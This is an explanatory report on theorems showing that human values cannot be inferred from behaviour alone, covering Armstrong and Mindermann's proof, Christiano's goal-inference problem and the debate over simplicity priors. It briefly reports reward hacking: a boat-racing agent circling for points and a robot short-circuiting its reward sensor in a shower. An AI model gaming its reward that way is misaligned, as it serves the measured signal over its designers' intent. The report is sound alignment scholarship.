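# Impossibility results on inferring values from behaviour, and why reward modelling changed little in response

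## The problem of learning what people want from what they do

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to work out what people want so that a machine can act on it. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the route a driver takes, the film a viewer picks, or the answer a rater marks as better. Since 2015 researchers have produced several arguments, and at least one proof, that behaviour alone cannot show what people want. The same behaviour is consistent with many different goals, and choosing among them requires an assumption about how well the person pursues their goals. The companies that build language models nevertheless came to rely on reward modelling, which also infers what people want from their choices, and the theoretical results seem to have changed that method very little.

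The main reason to infer what people want, rather than have a programmer write it down, is that written goals go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers had given it the score as its only goal, and it found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course.

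### Rewards, policies and planners

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway.

At any moment she is in some *state*, which includes how many days she has left, how many pages she has done and how much sleep she has lost. In each state she can take certain *actions*, such as writing, sleeping or seeing friends, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. A *reward function* gives each combination of state and action a number for how much she wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann let the numbers run from −1 to 1, so a night's sleep might get 0.3 and handing the paper in on time 0.9. Her *policy* describes what she would do in every state, including states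 she never reaches.

The *planner* is the process, with all its biases, that turns the student's reward function into her policy. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Any p and R that together reproduce the observed policy form a *planner-reward pair*. The student's planner evidently includes a habit of underestimating how long writing takes, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

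In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This has advantages over simply copying the behaviour, because a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy and carries over better to new surroundings. Copying the student's movements around one library won't help a program in a different library, but if it has inferred that she wants a quiet desk, it can look for one there. It might even find her a better desk than she would have found herself, and this hope of outdoing the person matters for the rest of this report.

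A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it down to a known set of alternatives. Strictly speaking, reward functions are never identifiable, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in the student's reward function doesn't change her best course of action, so no observation could distinguish the two versions, and none needs to. Other ambiguities matter, but more varied evidence can resolve them. If she works in the library every evening, she may be there for the quiet or for the company, and observing her on an evening when her friends are elsewhere will help to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that varied evidence resolves such ambiguities for people who act optimally. They proved that once the observer allows that a person may be irrational, every possible reward function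 fits any observed policy, given a suitable planner.

A *reward model* is a network that engineers train on human judgements to score outputs, and they use its scores to train another model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modelling as a general research direction for getting machines to follow their users' intentions. Its best-known form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes RLHF as the fine-tuning step after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and credits it to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and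 colleagues.

### Revealed preference and its critics

Economists were making the same inference about shoppers decades earlier. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in a 1948 article, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. The economist need not ask her anything or speculate about her mind. But the inference assumes that she chose rationally.

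Armstrong and Mindermann say this is often an acceptable approximation, but then raise the standard objection that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. The student could have met her deadline, so a literal reading of her behaviour would imply that she wanted to lose sleep over it and then miss it.

Behavioural economists have spent half a century showing that many such errors are systematic, so they do not cancel out with more data the way random errors would. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. Shah and colleagues use this reversal as an example of a bias that a good inference method ought to handle. A consistent planner, who discounts each day's delay by the same factor γ, would not switch. She first compares 100γ³⁰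 with 110γ³¹, and dividing both by γ³⁰ gives 100 and 110γ, the same comparison she will face when the thirty days are up. People who do switch have revealed opposite preferences about the same two payments, and an observer cannot work out which to honour by collecting more data of the same kind.

False beliefs cause the same problem. A man who crosses town to a restaurant, unaware that it closed last week, does not want to end up at a locked door. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built both kinds of departure into a model of how people plan, and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's moves in a simple grid world. Because the model allowed for error, a detour could reflect a taste, a temptation or a mistake about what was open, so a handful of actions often failed to single out one set of preferences.

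In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people's choices can be a poor guide to their welfare even when they choose deliberately and without error. People sometimes act from duty or commitment, knowing that it will leave them worse off.

Economists still use revealed preference despite the behavioural critique, which is itself disputed. But the critique shows that economists need both people's choices and an assumption about how people choose to infer preferences, and that this assumption does not come from the choices.

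### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano considered whether inferring what a person wants would still be difficult with unlimited evidence. He supposed that we have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy goal inference problem and judged it wide open.

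The terms of the problem are very generous. The answer may be approximate and need not be a reward function. Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 paper on biases, explained in *What is ambitious value learning?* that assuming something like the table allows the researcher to place a person in any simulated environment, with invented memories of their life so far, and see what they do. One reader objected that a person with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a good reason to give up on finding a person's true utility function.

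Christiano's post dates from 2015. The version on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, is a repost from the autumn of 2018, when Shah included it in a series on value learning. Shah and colleagues cite the post under 2015, and Christiano wrote it about six months before a companion essay dated 4 October 2015. He had therefore described the problem before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and before the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, which he led.

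Even unlimited data leaves a problem to solve. In most of machine learning a better model is a more accurate one, but here the lookup table is already perfectly accurate. A machine that acts on it will do what the student would have done, including missing deadlines. In Christiano's words, a perfect model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the student, a machine has to reject some of her policy as error and keep the rest. To tell which is which, it needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair".

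Shah and colleagues give two explanations of the student's behaviour. In the first, she wanted to finish early but underestimated the time required. In the second, she overestimated the time required and wanted to finish even later than she did. The second is absurd, but it predicts her behaviour just as well, so the reason every reader picks the first must come from something other than the record of what she did. The choice matters because a helper that believed the first explanation would tell her to allow more time, while one that believed the second would slow her down.

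Christiano doubted that anyone could simply write down the error model. The models in use were very simple, such as one that assumed people choose at random but favour better options. He thought that fully describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. Cognitive science might help, or it might show that the question was never well defined. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't solve the problem, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them.

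A commenter on the forum LessWrong was not persuaded. In the discussion under a post by Kaj Sotala, they argued that people's decisions reveal their true utility functions, whatever those are, and that a good enough inference system could recover them. This is close to Samuelson's position. Christiano replied with the lookup table. The commenter granted that extracting a utility function is harder than predicting behaviour, but still thought it tractable, with perhaps a few hundred lines of code needed to describe the right structure. They proposed an experiment with Atari games, predicting that a program trained to imitate expert players would inherit their errors and level off, while one trained by IRL on the same play should work out roughly what earns points and then overtake the experts.

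Christiano agreed that the second program would probably play better. But he replied that, with unlimited data and detailed enough descriptions of each state, most published IRL models would end up copying the experts' most common move, because a flexible reward function can award points for whatever the experts did. The Atari proposal is attractive because we know before seeing any data that a game has a score and that expert players are mostly trying to raise it. Neither fact has an equivalent in a person's life.

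A more promising way around the problem is to let people correct themselves. They would be given more information and time, and an outcome would count as good to the extent that they would judge it good after long deliberation. Christiano favoured something like this. But when a reader put a related scheme to Shah, he answered that it also contains a model of mistakes, in which anything people do may be an error except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most, and possibly good enough. It could still be false, since people may also be wrong about how they want their lives to go.

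### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The other response is to ask for less. Christiano's companion essay, which survives in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, distinguishes two kinds of value learning. *Ambitious value learning* aims to learn what people ultimately want well enough to act on it in new situations, better than they could. If the user died tomorrow, such a system could keep pursuing her goals. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to hold elsewhere. For example, a system could learn that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, without trying to learn her ultimate goals.

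Christiano described narrow value learning in terms of a person's subgoals. Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?*, described it in terms of the resulting behaviour, so plain imitation also counts. The easy goal inference problem concerns ambitious value learning. In a narrow enough domain, people act more or less rationally, a crude model of their errors is roughly right, and inference works. Christiano's example was driving from one point to another, which he contrasted with designing a city or running a company.

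Narrow learning can also exceed human performance. Shah observed that a supervisor can often judge a performance she could not give, just as someone who cannot juggle can see which of two jugglers dropped fewer balls. A system that learns from such judgements can surpass its teacher without a theory of why she performs badly, provided her judgements are sound.

Researchers disagree about whether narrow learning is enough, and Christiano argued both sides. A sufficiently capable machine will make long-term plans that no human would think of, and it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious version covers those plans. But a machine might learn a few robust goals, such as keeping its user in effective control of it, without needing a view on population ethics. Christiano expected effective narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, though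 he admitted that nobody understood the connection very well.

Shah classed nearly all work on learning from preferences as narrow, which would seem to include RLHF and spare it the worst of the problem. But he also ranked narrow systems by the range of inputs on which they behave sensibly, and noted that a system that behaves well on all possible inputs starts to look like the ambitious kind. A chatbot that answers questions about tax law, grief and molecular biology ranks high on that scale.

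## The proof that any values can fit any behaviour

Suppose a woman eats cake for supper when she is tired and salad when she is rested. An automated assistant that orders her food has watched this for years and can predict her choice perfectly. To do better than copy her when she is tired, it has to know whether she really wants cake, or wants salad and is too tired to stick to it. In a 2018 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the assistant cannot work this out from her behaviour alone. Their theorem also leaves open much odder possibilities, such as that she has no preferences at all, or that she loathes everything she eats.

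### Two sensible readings

The example has two states (tired and rested) and two actions (cake and salad), so there are four possible policies, including hers. For simplicity, supper has no effect on how tired she is the next day. The rewards below are invented and use the paper's scale from −1 to 1.

| Reading | Planner | Tired: cake | Tired: salad | Rested: cake | Rested: salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
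| Cake is a lapse | Rested: takes the better option. Tired: takes cake regardless | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cake is what she wants when tired | Always takes the better option | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If cake is a lapse and the assistant orders it on a tired evening, she gets 0.1 instead of 0.6 and loses 0.5. If she really wants cake when tired and the assistant orders salad, she gets 0.3 instead of 0.7 and loses 0.4. An assistant that gave the lapse reading a probability w would do best to order salad when 0.5w is greater than 0.4(1 − w), or when w is above 4/9. But both readings predict the same suppers, so her record gives the assistant no reason to change w.

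Knowing the planner would not be enough to determine her rewards either. In the lapse reading, the planner ignores her rewards on tired evenings, so any two numbers could go in the tired columns without changing what she eats. Most people would put 0.1 and 0.6 there because they assume her tastes stay the same and only her self-control varies. That is a *normative assumption*, one about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and it cannot be learned from observation alone.

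### Theorem 1

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the environment completely and, as with Christiano's lookup table, knows the person's whole policy π, so further watching would teach it nothing. The observer must choose among the planner-reward pairs (p, R) that reproduce π, which they call *compatible* with π.

Under Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Also, if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

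To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. The second half just restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. The paper calls the proof trivial, but it shows that compatibility rules out no reward functions and hardly any planners.

The problem is not limited to the one silly planner used in the proof, because every reward function fits the woman's behaviour under the same number of planners. If each of the four rewards in the cake example can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners, about 1.07 billion, produce the woman's actual policy. An assistant that started out treating every planner as equally likely would therefore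 finish with the same beliefs about what she wants that it started with.

The likelihood of π given R is the sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) P(p), so calculating it requires P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

A longer record of the same kind does not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a small general version of this. If two worlds generate the same archive of observations but different actions are right in each, any procedure that uses only the archive behaves identically in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds then add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the archive grows. Economists face the same difficulty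 when they estimate what people want and believe from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that they cannot uniquely recover either without strong prior assumptions that are hard to verify.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

An assistant might not need to know the true reward function if some cautious policy did tolerably well under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem from another setting to rule out such a policy.

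In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. In each state, an unknown function distorts the true reward into the observed one. The *regret* of a policy is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would have. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every true reward function and every distortion is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

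The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. True rewards run from 0 to 1. If the true reward is R in the original world, it is 1 − R in the mirror world, where the distortion is adjusted so that the robot observes the same signals in both. The robot therefore behaves identically in both, and if it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn over t steps in the original world. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror world is then t − m. The robot's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the world in which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

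Armstrong and Mindermann applied this to people by treating a person's policy as a distorted version of the ideal one. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the opposite of R is −R, and by Theorem 1 both are compatible with whatever the person does. So whichever compatible pair the assistant chooses, it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

In the cake example, the most extreme reward functions give 1 to one food and −1 to the other, so the worst possible loss is 2 an evening. An assistant that orders cake with probability q loses 2(1 − q) on average if she wants cake and 2q if she wants salad. The larger of these is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q = 1/2. An assistant that always orders the same food risks losing the full 2. Any deterministic policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting also risks the maximum loss, because a reward function can give −1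 to whatever the assistant does and 1 to everything else. This may be why their introduction calls the potential regret near-maximal, although the bound they quote is only half the maximum.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related bound. In the worst case, at least half of the attainable value is lost, because no policy can be optimal for both a typical reward function and its inverse.

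These results describe the worst case but don't establish how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, since allowing every distortion removes any connection between what the robot observes and what is true. They took it as a reason to spell out how the robot's observations relate to the truth.

### Why simplicity does not help

The usual remedy for results of this type is to prefer simple hypotheses. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists draw the straight line because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the hypothesis that a woman eats her food because she hates it.

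They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Bédard (2025) proves by contradiction in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that no program can compute this quantity in general. If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits and print it. That longer program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, contradicting the string's complexity.

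Armstrong and Mindermann therefore showed how to build certain *degenerate* pairs from any other compatible pair with very little extra code, instead of calculating the complexity of any pair. In the cake example, the degenerate pairs look like this.

| Planner | Tired: cake | Tired: salad | Rested: cake | Rested: salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
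| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the indifferent planner she wants nothing and eats by reflex. With the greedy planner everything she does is exactly what she wants, and her regret is zero. With the anti-greedy planner she dislikes whatever she eats and picks it on that account, at a cost of one point every evening. (The paper prints this regret as −1, but by its own definition it is +1.)

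An assistant acting on the zero rewards has no reason to prefer either food, and tossing a coin on tired evenings would lose 0.25 on average if cake is a lapse and 0.2 if she wants it. If it acts on the greedy pair, it orders cake when she is tired. That loses 0.5 if cake is a lapse and nothing if she wants it, since the greedy pair ranks the foods as that sensible reading does. But the greedy pair would endorse anything she did, so it cannot count any of her choices as a mistake. If the assistant acts on the anti-greedy pair, it orders salad when she is tired, which is right if cake is a lapse and loses 0.4 if it isn't. It also orders cake when she is rested, which is wrong on both sensible readings.

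The construction can start from any reading, such as the lapse reading. Running that reading's planner on its reward function gives her policy π. The indifferent pair consists of a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, and a reward function of zero. The greedy pair consists of the greedy planner and a reward function that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Reversing the signs of both gives the anti-greedy pair, where reversing a planner means feeding it −R instead of R. Each step takes a line or two in an ordinary programming language. For instance, the greedy planner's search for the highest reward is a short loop.

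How much complexity these steps add depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the three constructions, nor the sign reversal applied to any pair, adds more than c bits. They prove in Proposition 7 that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with π. The proof applies each construction to that simplest pair, which produces the degenerate pairs and adds at most c bits to each.

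By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. Reversing the signs in the lapse reading describes a woman who always prefers cake (−0.1 against −0.6 for salad), but takes the worse option when rested and takes cake regardless when tired. An assistant that believed this would order cake every evening. If cake is in fact a lapse, the assistant would lose 0.5 every evening, whereas copying her choices would lose 0.5 only on tired evenings.

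A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its description can shift the odds between (p, R) and (−p, −R) by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, where c is the number of bits needed to add the two minus signs and should be tiny.

### What counts as a reasonable language

These propositions depend heavily on the language being "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the result is false in some languages. For example, a language could encode the sensible pair as the single character 0 and require an enormous program for every other pair. Changing languages alters complexities by at most a constant d, the length of a translator between them, so a language that differs by d from a c-reasonable one is itself (c + 2d)-reasonable. But d has no upper limit. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that a suitable choice of machine can reverse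 which of two strings counts as simpler.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to identify a natural programming language mathematically by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to emulate. He proved that no such weighting exists over the set of all computers, and suggested that every other attempt must fail too. The claim that real programming languages are reasonable therefore rests on inspecting them. It seems a safe claim, since negation and a loop take little code in every language people use, and a description of a human's entire policy would be vastly longer than either.

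### Counting running time

The degenerate pairs may be short but slow. The greedy planner, for example, has to try every action to find the highest reward, and each time the reward function runs the whole policy again to check whether she would take that action. A measure that penalised slow programs might therefore exclude this pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the lengths of the planner's and reward function's programs, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither affects the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores its input and so takes no longer to run than her policy. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, they only sketched a proof, which changes the set-up slightly to let planners read the reward function's source code. A planner can then detect that this code is just a wrapper around π, run π once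 and stop.

They also answered some proposed repairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone does not rule out the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one can get around this requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. In the cake example, using the indifferent pair for tired evenings gives the same planner as the lapse reading, but a reward of zero where the lapse reading has her preferring salad. An assistant that inferred this pair would have diagnosed her weakness correctly but would not know what to order for her on those evenings.

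### The part that is only conjecture

The propositions show that no compatible pair is simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c bits, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. It might be equally simple, in which case a preference for simplicity would not decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the sensible pair is considerably more complex, so that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. They state this as part of an informal theorem early in the paper, but later call it Conjecture 9, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of a sensible pair, and finding one would more or less solve the original problem.

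A pair determines the policy π, so by the chain rule in Bédard's notes, the pair's complexity equals, up to a constant, the complexity of π plus the length of the shortest program that produces the pair from the most compressed form of π. For the degenerate pairs, that program is a line or two. The conjecture amounts to the claim that it is long for the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A sensible planner has to get the size of this effect right for one individual, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the sensible pair contains a lot of information, but so does π, and these numbers might all be recoverable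 from it.

The argument that bears directly on the conjecture is that judgements of rationality depend on more than the behaviour being judged. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of questions in a survey also alters what people report about their own values. So if someone calls the woman's cake a lapse, his judgement reflects his culture, his temperament and perhaps how the question was put, as well as her behaviour. This is good evidence that some of the information has to come from outside the policy, but it doesn't establish how much.

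Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have failed for several thousand years to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. They call this indicative rather than a proof, which seems right, since some short rules have taken people a very long time to find.

Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier, less formal version of the argument, added that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning engineers use to keep their models simple, though he thought it suggested those would fail too. People still disagree about whether a preference for simplicity might succeed in some other form.

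### Looking inside the agent

Everything so far treats the woman as a black box, but her brain contains more than a policy. Armstrong's examples give mixed evidence on how much looking inside it would help.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong described an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, with the switch releasing it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys. If the switch is tiredness and the buttons are salad and cake, the agent could be a woman who wants salad but lapses when tired, a woman who always wanted cake and is finally too tired to be good, or a woman whose tastes vary. The description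 above is the agent's complete algorithm, so there is nothing further to inspect, and the question of what it wants remains open. One reader objected that a retractable pen also has a button and nobody asks what the pen wants. Armstrong answered that many of the values people have not examined closely behave much like his agent.

The poker player Alice is a more hopeful case. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and be calling in order to lose and flatter him. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote a short program for each. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above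 a half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can tell which one is trying to win the money. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it concerns only what can be inferred from the policy.

Reading the code works only if the variable called "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* considers what would justify believing that. For example, if the number Alice computes from Bob's manner rose whenever he had a good hand, it would be reasonable to treat it as her estimate of his cards. Brains don't come with labelled variables, so an observer would have to find this kind of evidence for each one.

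Even then, inferring values requires some normative assumption. Suppose a scan showed that on tired evenings the woman still rates salad above cake while reaching for the cake. Most people would call the cake a lapse, but only because they count the rating as her preference and the reaching as an error. Treating regret the next morning as evidence of what somebody wanted, which *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* recommends as particularly useful, also requires such an assumption.

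Yet people constantly infer each other's values from behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, since the theorem applies to human observers too. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong called value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could extract those shared assumptions from people and use them. A commenter objected that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, since the impossibility result applies to both. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but did not think either problem was insoluble.

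## The dispute over whether simplicity can pick out the right values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits a person's policy, but they only conjectured that the sensible pair is more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, thought they had given very little support for the conjecture. In a critique of the paper, he argued that the sensible pair might itself be the simplest way to generate the policy. In that case Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, might pick it out.

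### Why the sensible pair might be the shortest

Kokotajlo called this possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. To see how it could be true, suppose that the shortest program for the cake-eater's policy is a billion bits long, and that it runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. Every degenerate pair contains her policy, and the shortest way to write that policy is to write out the sensible pair and run it. The indifferent pair would then be the sensible pair plus some extra code. If the extra code takes 20 bits, a search through programs in order of length would reach the sensible pair first. A prior that halves with each extra bit would make the sensible pair about a million times as probable as the indifferent one. This scenario is consistent with the paper's propositions.

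Kokotajlo then replied to the paper's reasons for the conjecture. Human biases are intricate, but that makes every description of the woman's behaviour long, including the degenerate ones. The sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does any program that outputs the policy, because many programs output the same policy and picking one adds information. Philosophers have failed to find a simple rule for inferring values, but physicists haven't finished their work either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics. Kokotajlo suspected that his hypothesis was false, and claimed only that the paper gave very weak evidence against it.

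A reviewer had noticed the same gap before publication. The version of the paper submitted to NeurIPS treated the extra complexity of the sensible pair as a formal assumption, which the reviewer called strong and unjustified. The reviewer then found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version calls the claim a conjecture.

### Laws and initial conditions

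Kokotajlo also argued that the paper's reasoning proves too much, because if it worked, it would seem to show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This division also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be a void, with a single law stating that E then happens, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Either version can use the shortest description of E, so each is about as simple as the real laws and conditions.

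Dividing laws from conditions wrongly would matter in physics too. To work out whether missiles would have flown if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes online, a physicist changes the conditions and keeps the laws. In the version with the void, history would have gone exactly as it did, whatever conditions the physicist changed.

Armstrong was not persuaded, because every physical theory he knew of clearly separated laws from conditions. Another reader suggested that physics might be easier because physical laws turn each state of the world into the next, so the history of the universe contains an enormous number of examples of the laws at work. A person supplies only one policy, and nobody sees the reward function that went into it. To learn the woman's planner the way physicists learn laws, an observer would have to see what she would do if she had other rewards. This difference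 weakens the analogy, but it doesn't fill the gap in the paper, because Kokotajlo's hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

### What the sensible pair contains besides the policy

Armstrong's main reply was that the sensible pair contains information about which behaviours are biases. From any planner-reward pair one can calculate a *bias function*, which gives the reward lost through the person's mistakes in each state. On the lapse reading of the cake example, it is 0.5 when the woman is tired and 0 when she is rested. For each of the degenerate pairs, it is the same number in every state. A sensible account of a whole person would assign a particular loss to almost every situation in her life. It would count anchoring as a bias, for instance, but not her willingness to pay more for chocolate that tastes better. So the sensible pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program that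 outputs both the policy and the bias function.

Armstrong compared this to two zipped files, each compressed as far as possible. One unzips to a picture and a blank square, and the other unzips to the same picture and a second detailed picture. If the two pictures are even slightly independent, the file that holds both has to be larger.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because under his hypothesis the two files would be almost the same size. He has a point, since a photograph's negative is as detailed as the photograph, yet adding it to the file takes only a line of code. A person's biases might also add very little, if a short program could work them out from her behaviour, or they might add as much as an unrelated photograph would. Armstrong granted that such a program might exist, but thought it less likely because nobody has found one. That is weak evidence, since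 nobody has had a complete human policy to try a program on.

There is at least one short candidate. The woman's policy includes what she would say if someone asked her which of her suppers were mistakes, so a program could look up and record her answer for every state. Armstrong and Mindermann rejected using people's own assessments in this way because those assessments change with a person's history and with how someone presents the issue. But specifying one way of asking may not take many bits. It would take about ten if there were a thousand ways. Her answers might be a poor guide to her values. If they were a good guide, the conjecture would probably be false, although the degenerate pairs would still be about as short as the sensible one.

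### How many rivals there are

Rohin Shah defended the paper's conclusion with a different argument. Many planner-reward pairs are probably about as complex as the sensible one. If there are N of them, the chance that the sensible pair is the simplest is roughly 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large.

Kokotajlo answered that theories of similar complexity can still be ranked by simplicity. Adding a pointless twist to a theory produces another that is nearly as simple, but a search for the simplest theory will not select it, because it contains both the original theory and the twist. This answer addresses rivals that are embellished copies of the sensible pair, but not rivals built in some other way, which Shah's argument also counts.

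The figure of 1/N also assumes that the correct pair is no more likely than the others to be simple. Shah found the opposite view appealing in physics, where the universe may run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If he is right, the shortest program for the woman's policy probably describes something else, such as how her brain grew and learned, and splitting that policy into a planner and a reward function takes further work.

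Kokotajlo largely agreed. He expected better theories of the mind to describe many components, and people to argue about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on. He also suspected that a search for short programs would turn up bizarre ones. One might simulate a universe with simple laws, wait for its inhabitants to write out a person's policy conspicuously, and copy it. Penalising slow programs might exclude this one, but he did not know whether the sensible pair would then score best.

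Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed more about what the paper had established than about people. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. How the brain produces behaviour is as relevant to it as any theorem, and neuroscientists have not settled that question either.

### The reversed reward function

Armstrong also objected that even if the sensible pair were the simplest, simplicity couldn't separate it from the pair with both signs reversed, in which the woman's values are the opposite (Proposition 8). Kokotajlo thought this would count against Occam's razor everywhere, since one can invert part of any theory and cancel the change with a second inversion. Occam's razor plainly works in other fields, so he concluded that the argument must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that the razor works elsewhere, but concluded that inferring values is different.

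*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains the difference using a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer would build the same satellites whichever she believed. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, however, can make an enormous practical difference, because a machine that maximised one might act very differently from a machine that maximised the other. A commenter gave the example of one machine that infers a man drinks coffee by mistake, and another that infers he avoids heroin by mistake, because people who try heroin then act as if they want it.

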